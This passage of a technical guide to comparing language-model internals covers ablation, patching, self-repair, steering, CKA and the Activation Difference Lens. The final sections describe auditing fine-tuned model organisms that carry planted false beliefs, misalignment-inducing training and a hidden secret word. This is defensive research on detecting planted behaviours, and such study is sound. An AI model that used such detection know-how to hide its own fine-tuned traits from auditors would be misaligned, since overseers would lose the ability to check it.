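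| Diffing Toolkit | A base model and a fine-tuned variant | New methods between October 2025 and June 2026 |
| NNsight | Any runs that the user scripts | Version 0.8.4 in November 2026 |
| TransformerLens | Any runs that the user scripts | Version 3.0 in April 2026 |
| Neuronpedia | Individual latents | New tool in August 2026 |

The repository for PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* still describes it as under active development by a small team. LIT remains a reasonable choice for comparing predictions, but NNsight, TransformerLens and the Diffing Toolkit are safer for comparing the internals of current language models.

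### Lining up the two runs

Before subtracting activations, the researcher must check that both columns contain the same measurement. Models often use different names for the same part. As Dumas explains in *nnterp*, GPT-2 stores its layers under `transformer.h` and Llama under `model.layers`. His library, built on NNsight, gives them common names. The TransformerLens migration guide describes a similar solution, which adds uniform hook points (places where code can read or change an activation) to the original model.

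Matching names aren't enough if the numbering differs. For example, the list of hidden states that the Hugging Face library returns starts with the embeddings, so entry 20 is the output of the layer that the code numbers 19. If one column is a layer behind, the measured difference is

$$h^B_\ell - h^A_{\ell-1} = (h^B_\ell - h^A_\ell) + (h^A_\ell - h^A_{\ell-1})$$

The first bracket is the activation difference the researcher wanted. The second is everything that layer $\ell$ of the reference model adds to the residual stream, which could easily be larger than the first.

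Software updates can cause similar errors. In version 0.6.2 of NDIF's *nnsight*, a GPT-2 layer returned a group of values, and item 0 held the activations for all the prompts. In version 0.8.4, the layer returns the activations directly, so item 0 holds only the first prompt's activations. An old script that reads item 0 may therefore drop all prompts but the first without raising an error.

The tokens have to match too. The simplest test is to run a few hundred texts through each model's tokenizer and check that the token IDs are identical. If only one tokenizer adds a special token at the start, every later position is off by one. If the tokenizers split words differently, the researcher can compare activations only where both have just finished the same stretch of text, such as at the ends of words.

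Padding is filler added to make the texts in a batch the same length. If a 40-token text has 60 tokens of padding, a plain average over positions takes 60% of its values from padding. Some software puts padding on the left and some on the right. With left padding, the "first five tokens" of a short text may all be padding. Researchers should pad on the same side for both models and leave padding out of every average.

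Finally, both models need the same numerical precision. Computers round activations to a limited set of values, and the gaps between those values depend on the number format. The table shows the gap for numbers near 100.

| Format | Bytes per number | Gap between neighbouring values near 100 |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 4 | 0.000008 |
| float16 | 2 | 0.0625 |
| bfloat16 | 2 | 0.5 |

If fine-tuning raises an activation from 100 to 100.2, the change disappears in bfloat16. A rise to 100.3 shows up as a rise of 0.5. The Diffing Toolkit's dashboard can load models in float32, which is worth using when the differences are small.

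### Loading the same model twice

A cheap test of the whole setup is to load the reference model in both columns and confirm that the difference is zero up to rounding. The researcher should load it twice, through the same code that will later load the two different models. Passing one loaded model to both columns would skip the steps most likely to contain a mistake. It also helps to measure the difference relative to the size of the activation:

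$$r = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{second}} - h_{\text{first}} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{first}} \rVert}$$

With identical settings and hardware, $r$ is often exactly zero. It may be slightly above zero if the two runs use different batch sizes or processors, because these can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. A large value means something is wrong, such as a shifted layer or a model still in training mode, where some networks randomly switch off activations.

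This test can't catch a mistake that affects both columns equally. If both read layer 19 instead of layer 20, the difference is still zero. To catch such a mistake, the researcher can add a known vector to the residual stream after layer 20 in one column. The comparison should then show a difference of zero at layer 19 and exactly that vector at layer 20. Loading the changed model in both columns is also worthwhile, since its tokenizer or settings may cause problems that the reference model doesn't have.

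### Storage

Methods that train a dictionary need many activations, and researchers often save them to disk first. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers per token. For 50 million tokens at one layer, with 2 bytes per number, two models need

$$50{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}304 \times 2 \times 2 \approx 461\ \text{billion bytes}$$

or about 461 GB. Using float32 doubles this to 922 GB. Saving all 26 layers at 2 bytes per number would take about 12 TB.

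Simpler methods need far less storage. The comparison in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used only 50,000 tokens, whose activations would take about 0.46 GB to store at the same width. A researcher who wants only the average difference can keep a running sum and save no individual activations. The Diffing Toolkit caches activations only for the methods that need them cached, and computes them as it runs for the others.

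If the researcher needs only differences, subtracting before saving halves the storage. It also preserves small changes if the models run in float32. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.2 are about 0.001 apart, so saving the difference in bfloat16 would still record a rise from 100 to 100.2.

### How a display can mislead

Side-by-side displays encourage people to look at a few striking examples, which may not be typical. Tenney and colleagues show a better approach with a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to. They first compare two examples in LIT, then measure accuracy across a whole group. For jobs held mostly by men, when the pronoun referred to the worker, the model was right 83% of the time with male pronouns and 37.5% with female ones. A single pair of sentences couldn't have shown how common the error was. When a tool ranks examples by how much two models differ, a random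 sample is also worth checking, and LIT has a button for selecting one.

Colours can mislead when each panel has its own scale. If a heat map gives the darkest colour to the largest value in its panel, activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in the reference model will look identical to activations of 1, 2 and 4 in the changed model, although every value is ten times larger. Equal values can also look different. If the reference model has 1, 2 and 4 and the changed model has 1, 2 and 40, the first two cells look ten times weaker in the changed model. Both panels should share one scale, or a third panel should show the difference between them, with a neutral colour for zero. LIT's maps of which words influenced a prediction show the exact value when the user points at a word, so users can check what the colours mean.

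An accurate picture of the activations may still show differences that don't affect the output, or miss a change that does, as in the toy network from the first section. Showing the KL divergence between the two models' predictions next to the heat maps would reveal both problems.

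## Comparing one model with and without an intervention

When researchers compare a model with and without an intervention, the hard part is designing the intervention. To remove an attention head, for example, they have to choose a vector to replace its output, because the later layers still need one. That choice affects how important the head appears to be.

### What to put in a component's place

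Let $A(x)$ be a component's activation on input $x$, and let $M_A(x, a)$ be the model's output when the researcher sets that activation to $a$. Common types of ablation differ only in the value of $a$. In the table, $X'$ is another input drawn at random from the same dataset.

| Ablation | Value of $a$ | Question | Loss in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What if the component added nothing? | 41 |
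| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | What if it gave its average output on every input? | 17 |
| Resample | $A(X')$ | What if its output belonged to a different input? | 32 |
| Optimal | $a^*$ | How well could the model do with no information about the input from this component? | 16 |

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the optimal value as the constant that minimises the expected loss:

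$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's output, and $L$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from it. Because $a^*$ has no formula, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

The losses in the table come from an invented example. A component outputs 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half, and the rest of the model squares that number, so the intact outputs are 1 and 9. Zero ablation always gives an output of 0, for an average squared error of (1 + 81) / 2 = 41. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with 2, which gives 4 and an error of 17. Resampling picks the right value half the time and is off by 8 otherwise, for an error of 32. The best constant replacement is the square root of 5, which gives an output of 5 and an error of 16.

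No replacement chosen without looking at the input can do better than $a^*$, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest of them. Any loss above the loss from $a^*$ must therefore come from the replacement value and not from the missing information. Li and Janson call this extra loss "spoofing". The replacement may make later layers treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other activations in a way that never happened in training. In the example, spoofing accounts for 25 of the 41 points of error under zero ablation.

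The proportion can be even higher in a real model. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on prompts that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance therefore came from the choice of replacement.

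Mean ablation takes much less compute than optimal ablation, but the researcher has to choose which inputs to average over, because it removes only the information that varies among them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied the same task and found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's average output as a constant. It used mean ablation instead. Every original prompt repeats a name, so averaging over those prompts would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. The paper therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template, which removed that information and kept the grammar.

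The ranking of the methods also depends on the model. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. Its next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with mean ablation, to 48% with zero ablation and to between 18% and 27% with resampling. They took the resampled activations from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which probably reduced accuracy more than activations from similar prompts would have. When they ablated 90% of the neurons in RoBERTa, zero ablation preserved slightly more accuracy than mean ablation.

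### Patching in two directions

Patching between prompts replaces an activation with one from a carefully chosen partner prompt. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, saves the activations, and then reruns one prompt with a single activation from the other. For example, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one.

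Putting a component's clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer "Paris". Putting the component's corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation is necessary, which it is if the model stops answering "Paris".

The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose two heads carry information about the landmark.

| How the model uses the heads | Clean activation into corrupted run | Corrupted activation into clean run |
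|---|---|---|
| It needs both | Patching one head doesn't restore the answer | Patching one head removes the answer |
| Either is enough | Patching one head restores the answer | Patching one head doesn't remove the answer |

A researcher who patched single heads in only one direction would miss both heads in one of these cases. The result of each test also depends on the partner prompt. Both example prompts ask for a city, so a component that detects that the answer should be a city behaves the same way in both runs, and patching it has no effect.

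Zhang and Nanda compared two ways to corrupt a prompt: swapping in a similar word, as with the Colosseum, and adding random noise to the key words' vectors. When they patched the MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual questions, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as word swaps did. On the task with Mary and John, noise also disrupted the heads that copy the answer. On clean prompts, 58% of these heads' attention went to the correct name. With noise, 26% went to the correct name and 21% to the other one, a split that may never occur on ordinary text. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible.

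The results also depend on which words are changed. The method missed most of the heads that copy the answer when the second "John" was changed, but almost every version of it found all three when "Mary" and the first "John" were changed instead.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues' study of this task is the standard worked example of circuit analysis. The task is to predict the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John". Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit for the indirect object was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the subject. The indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, and its average probability was 49%.

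GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the model. They first patched the direct route from each head to the logits, using activations from the sentences with three different names. Patching three of the heads greatly reduced the logit difference. These "Name Mover" heads attend to a name and copy it. When they simulated a Name Mover attending to a single name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

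Patching two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (the layer number comes first), raised the logit difference. These "Negative Name Movers" lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps by making the model's predictions less confident, since confident mistakes produce a high loss in training.

They then patched the routes into the Name Movers and found four heads that direct the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name. Those heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. The model thus finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the one that remains. The full circuit has 26 heads. With all the other heads mean-ablated, it had a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the original.

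If this explanation is right, a second "Mary" should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence could have caused errors for other reasons, so they also tested one that repeated the subject, and the error rate was 0.4%.

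### Choosing an outcome measure

After an intervention, the researcher summarizes the change in the output as one number. For the prompt about Mary and John, the usual choices are the logit difference between the names, the probability of "Mary", the loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) and the KL divergence from the original prediction to the new one.

In a hypothetical example, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.50, "John" 0.02 and "them" 0.48. After an ablation, these probabilities become 0.25, 0.01 and 0.74.

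| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.15 |

The logit difference hasn't changed, because the model still prefers "Mary" to "John" by 25 to 1. The other measures change because the model has become less likely to output any name. The logit difference is the right measure for studying how the model chooses between the two names. Zhang and Nanda recommend it because it isn't affected by heads that promote names in general. A researcher looking for those heads would need one of the other measures.

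The measures can disagree in real experiments too. Zhang and Nanda looked for important heads on the indirect-object task by patching clean activations into corrupted runs. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. They detected the negative head 11.10 when they used the logit difference or the KL divergence, but not when they used probability. The original answer had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection.

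Published accuracy figures may differ because studies count correct answers differently. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small's accuracy on the indirect-object task as 79.7%, far below Wang and colleagues' 99.3%. Wang and colleagues compare only the two names, so a prompt can count as a success even if the model's most likely next word is "the". A stricter count would give a lower number, although the two studies' prompts may also differ.

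### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues also ablated all three Name Movers, the heads that copy the answer, at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads began to copy the name instead. They identified eight of these backup heads, only four of which closely resembled Name Movers before the ablation. Researchers call it self-repair when later components make up for a removed one in this way.

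Here is an invented illustration. A head contributes 1.5 to a logit difference of 3.0, so removing it should leave 1.5. But backup heads respond by adding 1.1, the logit difference is 2.6, and the measured drop is only 0.4. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect, meaning what the head itself adds to the correct token's logit. Applied to the logit difference in the example, this gives −0.4 − (−1.5) = 1.1.

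Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The head supplies 1.5 of the logit difference in an ordinary run, which is half of it, while the logit difference falls by only 0.4, or 13%, without the head. A researcher who reported only the 13% might conclude that the head hardly matters.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters by ablating whole layers with resampling on 1,209 factual prompts. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the rest of the model restored about 70% of the lost logit. Self-repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Something other than dropout, the cause Wang and colleagues had suggested, must therefore be able to produce self-repair.

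The model compensated for the ablation in two ways. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less once the attention layer that raised it was ablated. For example, if an attention layer adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the attention layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

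Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from models in several families and found self-repair on general text. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens removing a useful head improved the model's prediction. Researchers therefore can't use an average repair of 70% to correct the result of every ablation.

Some of the repair doesn't involve any component responding to the loss. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor roughly proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If $S$ is the scaling factor before the ablation and $S'$ the factor after it, a head in the last layer changes the logit by

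$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

This assumes that no MLP layer comes after the head. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the scaling factor falls so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scaling has offset more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

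Zero ablation affects the scaling most, so one suggestion is to avoid it. Researchers can also hold the scaling factor at its original value during the ablation, or use path patching to measure only the direct effect.

### Removing components together

Joint ablation, which removes a component and its backups at once, measures how much they contribute together. In the example with a logit difference of 3.0, suppose the backup heads contribute 0.2 before the intervention.

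| Removed | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | – |
| Main head | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Backup heads | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Main head and backup heads | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The separate drops add up to 0.6, but the joint drop is 1.7. The difference of 1.1 is the amount the backups restored when the main head was missing.

The researcher has to find the backups first, and they may be nearly inactive in an ordinary run. Wang and colleagues found theirs by repeating the path patching after removing the Name Movers. They also compared the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from each. If the circuit included every backup, the two should get worse together. This held when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, such as all the Name Movers. But 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, so they also searched for the worst cases. They found sets whose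 removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The model probably has other ways to do the task that their circuit leaves out.

Components can also interact when researchers restore them. Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. For groups of three, five and ten layers, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum. A strong result for a group of layers therefore doesn't mean any single layer in it has a strong effect.

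Removing more components usually does more damage, whether or not they are related. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with that of removing the same number of random components. If removing nine random heads also lowered the logit difference by 1.7, the joint drop in the table would be weak evidence of backups.

### Different ablations, different circuits

The choice of ablation can change which components end up in a circuit. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) show this with a transformer for symbolic regression, which reads a table of numbers and writes an equation that fits them. For each mathematical operator, they searched the part of the model that reads the data for the smallest set of components that still let the model write that operator when they ablated the rest of that part.

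They used mean ablation, averaging over 1,000 equations, and a form of resampling that averaged over versions of the same equation with a different operator. They scored circuits by how often the operator was among the model's top predictions and by the operator's logit score. The table gives the number of components in each circuit.

| Operator | Mean, accuracy | Resample, accuracy | Mean, logit | Resample, logit |
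|---|---|---|---|---|
| log | 50 | 84 | 47 | 47 |
| sin | 57 | 63 | 52 | 62 |
| cos | 61 | 77 | 77 | 81 |
| tan | 65 | 76 | 66 | 63 |

When van Breda and Acar scored circuits by accuracy, resampling gave a larger circuit for all four operators. With the logit score, the gap disappeared for log, shrank for cos, grew for sin and reversed slightly for tan. The search is partly random, so a gap of three components may not mean much, but a difference between 50 and 84 components is hard to attribute to chance.

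The scoring method affected more than circuit size. With mean ablation and the logit score, the circuit for log scored close enough to the full model to pass. But it never ranked log first on the test equations, whereas the full model did so 31% of the time.

Only 13 of the 28 circuits met all of van Breda and Acar's criteria. Many of the others failed because the ablation didn't remove the behaviour. When they replaced every component with its mean, sin was not among the model's top three predictions for any test equation. When they instead resampled activations from equations with cos, sin was still in the top three 70% of the time. The two operators are so similar that the replacement probably preserved much of the relevant information. With resampling, addition stayed in the top three 99% of the time, which they attribute to how common addition was in the training data.

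Before searching for the circuit behind a behaviour, researchers should ablate all the components at once. If the behaviour survives, that type of ablation can't show which components the model needs for it. If the behaviour disappears, they can search with two types of ablation and see which components appear in both circuits.

### Steering as a condition

Steering is another comparison between two runs of one model. If $h$ is the activation and $v$ is the direction under study, the steered activation is

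$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. A single steered run shows little, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's answers. The researcher can test several strengths, including zero, and repeat each test with random directions of the same length as $v$. It also helps to measure how well the steered model still predicts ordinary text. These results are invented:

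| Strength | Target behaviour, chosen direction | Target behaviour, random directions | Loss on ordinary text, chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 25% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 45% | 12% | 2.1 |
| 8 | 50% | 41% | 4.3 |

At strengths 2 and 4, the chosen direction makes the behaviour much more common, random directions hardly change it, and the model still predicts text normally. Strength 8 gives the highest rate but the weakest evidence in the table, because random directions have nearly the same effect there and the loss has more than doubled. The model is probably producing broken text that is wrongly scored as the behaviour. Testing only strength 8 would therefore give no good evidence about this direction.

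One random direction may have an unusually weak or strong effect, so it is better to average over several. Random directions are also a weak control, because many may have little effect on any behaviour. Researchers often compute $v$ by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. Shuffling the prompts between the two sets and subtracting again gives a stricter control, since the new direction comes from the same activations but has nothing to do with the behaviour. It will usually be shorter than $v$, so the researcher has to scale it to the same length.

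Steering can also change behaviours the researcher didn't intend to change. Barez and colleagues suggest a specificity score, which divides the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. If steering changes the rate of refusals by 30 percentage points and the rates of two unrelated behaviours by 5 points each, the score is 30 / (30 + 5 + 5), or 0.75. The score depends heavily on which control behaviours the researcher includes.

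The most informative controls may be prompts that closely resemble the target ones. *PatchBench* (2026) uses such controls to test four steering methods on four open models. For each model, it collects 50 prompts on which that model failed and generates similar prompts to check whether correcting the failure makes the model worse on them. It also uses MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to check for wider damage. Each method is tuned on separate prompts and its settings are fixed before the final test, so the researchers can't pick the strength that happens to look best. A steered model could still pick the right letters on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, while writing garbled prose, so the loss on ordinary text is also worth reporting.

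## Subtracting one model's activations from another's

A researcher who wants to ablate or steer something first has to know where to look. With two models, researchers usually find out by comparing their activations. Some reduce the comparison to one similarity score per layer. Others subtract one model's activations from the other's and try to interpret the resulting vector.

### One number for a whole layer

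The most popular score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. The researcher runs both models on the same inputs and puts the activations in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per entry of the activation. After subtracting each column's average, they compute the linear version of CKA as

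$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Its numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, and each entry of $XX^\top$ is the dot product of two inputs' activations. CKA is therefore high when pairs of inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other.

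Rotating the activations, reordering their entries or multiplying them by one number leaves CKA unchanged. Other invertible linear transformations, such as stretching a single direction, can change it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to be sensitive to these, because a score that ignored every invertible linear transformation would be the same for any two representations with at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. With CKA they could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting weights, which earlier scores had failed to do.

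A high score can hide differences between layers. For example, suppose a layer's activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, with variances of 10 and 2, and the second direction tracks whether a request is harmful. The table shows the CKA between this layer and several altered copies of it.

| Alteration | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Rotate all the activations | 1 |
| Add the same vector to every activation | 1 |
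| Delete the direction for harmful requests | 0.98 |
| Add an unrelated third direction with a variance of 2 | 0.98 |
| Make five copies of the direction for harmful requests | 0.83 |

A CKA score of 0.98 can result from losing important information or from adding something irrelevant. Duplicating features adds no information, yet it lowers the score much more than deleting the direction does. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) discusses this sensitivity to duplicated and rescaled features, and adds that a CKA score covers only the inputs in the sample. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) criticises CKA because its values have no intuitive meaning.

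Deleting the second direction has so little effect on CKA because CKA squares the variances. The second direction has a sixth of the total variance, but its squared variance is 4, compared with 100 for the first. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compares CKA with the normalized Bures similarity, a related score that doesn't square the variances. For the same deletion, that score is 0.91.

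### Known failures of CKA

The problem also occurs in real models. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) studied the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. They deleted the layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary, starting with those of lowest variance. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between a control pair of models with different random seeds. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Its accuracy was 80% with the full layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

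| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. Projection-weighted CCA, which is based on correlations between the two sets, looks best in this table but was too sensitive to the random seed. By this measure, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of a model trained with a different seed than from any other layer of its own model. Ding and colleagues found that the Procrustes distance was the most consistent across their tests, although on one set of models no measure did better than chance.

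CKA can also be low when little has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a single input's activation far enough brings the score between two otherwise identical sets close to zero. In an image classifier, they moved the activations for a whole class of images in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA soon fell to about zero, even though one linear classifier could still classify both the original and the altered sets with over 90% accuracy. Language models have natural outliers, such as the unusually large activations at the first token. If two models share these outliers, CKA could stay near 1 however much their activations differed at other tokens.

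Researchers can even train a network to produce the CKA scores they choose. Davari and colleagues retrained a classifier to change the CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They made all the layers look alike, then made them look different, and once made the grid of scores form a picture of a Christmas tree. Accuracy started at 85.9% and stayed above 85% each time. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but it shows that the score is only loosely tied to what a network does. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, found little research on whether similar representations go with similar behaviour.

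*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when there are many more features than inputs, and recommends a corrected version. With $p$ features and $n$ inputs, the expected score for independent random numbers is roughly $p/(p+n)$. At Gemma 2 2B's width of 2,304 features, this gives about 0.96 for 100 inputs and about 0.19 for 10,000.

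CKA can still show which layers changed most with little compute, provided the researcher compares each score with that of a control pair and uses enough inputs. But it discards useful information when comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy. CKA ignores rotations, which makes sense for two networks trained separately. A fine-tuned model, however, starts with the reference model's coordinates, so a rotation would be a real change. CKA also subtracts each model's average activation, so it can't detect fine-tuning that adds the same vector to every activation.

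### Averaging the difference

That constant vector is what the Activation Difference Lens looks for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced this method in October 2025. It starts with 10,000 web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. If $A$ is the reference model and $B$ the changed model, the average activation difference at token position $j$ is

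$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} \left[h^B_{\ell,j}(x_i) - h^A_{\ell,j}(x_i)\right]$$

where $x_i$ is a text and $\ell$ is the middle layer. The researchers do this for each of the first five positions, which gives five vectors.

Averaging the differences removes most of what is particular to any one text. If that part varies independently between texts, averaging over 10,000 of them shrinks it about a hundredfold, while anything that fine-tuning adds on every text stays the same size. The ratio of the length of $\bar\delta_j$ to the average length of the individual differences would show how much of the change is constant. A ratio near 1 means that almost all of it is constant, while unrelated differences would give a ratio near 0.01.

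The paper's running example is Gemma 3 1B, a small Google chat model, after training on synthetic documents with false advice about baking cakes. The documents recommend an oven at 450°F, butter straight from the freezer and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The web texts aren't about baking, so the reference model shouldn't represent cakes at their first five tokens. If the changed model does, the average difference should contain something related to cakes.

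### Turning the difference into words

The average difference is a list of numbers, and the method has two ways to turn it into words. The logit lens treats the vector as if it were the model's final activation. It applies the last normalisation step and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which converts activations into logits:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\bar\delta_j)\big)$$

The reading consists of the tokens with the highest probabilities. This takes almost no computation, but it skips every layer after the middle one. Those layers might transform the vector considerably, so the result isn't a prediction of how the output will change.

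Patchscope does use the later layers. The researcher gives the changed model a prompt that repeats a few words and numbers ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. They then replace the middle-layer activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to output a token that matches what the inserted vector represents.

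The scale matters a great deal because an activation difference is usually much shorter than an activation. The researchers first scaled $\bar\delta_j$ to the length of a typical activation, then tried 30 multiples of the result, from 0.5 to 200. A language model picked the multiple that gave the most coherent set of tokens. Because words from the prompt kept appearing in the results, the researchers used three prompts and kept only tokens that ranked highly with all of them.

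Picking the most coherent of 30 lists could make noise look meaningful, so the method needs a baseline. When the researchers used each model's average activation instead of the difference, far fewer of the resulting tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning.

For the cake model, Patchscope gave "Culinary" a probability of 52% and the Korean word for "you" 40%. "Masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science" ranked lower. A person could guess from these words that the training involved cooking, but not that the advice was wrong.

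### Steering with the difference

The last step is to steer the changed model with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ at every token. The researchers did this with 20 ordinary chat prompts. To choose the scale, they searched for the largest value at which a language model still judged at least eight of ten answers coherent. They ran this search on three prompts and averaged the results.

When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cake model began its answer with "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". Steering thus recovered the style of the training documents as well as their subject. Across the models tested this way, steered answers were much more similar to the fine-tuning data than unsteered ones.

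The method can also detect a preference that doesn't appear explicitly in the training data. One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The readings for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the joke generated with steering mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

The best layer depends on whether the token readings or steering matters more. In tests at four depths in two models, the token readings improved towards the end of the network and were best at the last layer, while steering got worse. The middle layer was a compromise. The best early token position also varied between models, which is a reason to keep the five vectors separate. Later positions in the text generally carried less information.

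### Testing the method with an agent

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests the method on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Type of training | Organisms |
|---|---|
| Synthetic documents containing false facts | 20 |
| Bad advice that also causes wider misalignment | 6 |
| A word-guessing game with a secret word | 6 |
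| Number sequences that teach a love of cats | 1 |

A language model, given a description of the training, judged which of the 20 highest-ranked Patchscope tokens for each organism were relevant. At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the tokens were relevant, depending on the model and type of training. GPT-5 mini rated more tokens as relevant than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5, but with all three judges, the activation difference gave many more relevant tokens than the baselines.

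Relevant tokens are useful only if someone can work out the training from them. To test this, the researchers gave an agent based on GPT-5 the readings and both steered and unsteered answers to the 20 prompts. The agent had to describe the fine-tuning without any hint about its subject, and could send a limited number of prompts to both models. For comparison, other agents received only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could chat with both models.

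Another language model graded each description from 1 to 5 against the true objective. Roughly, a 2 meant that the agent had found the broad subject, and a 4 or 5 required specific details.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

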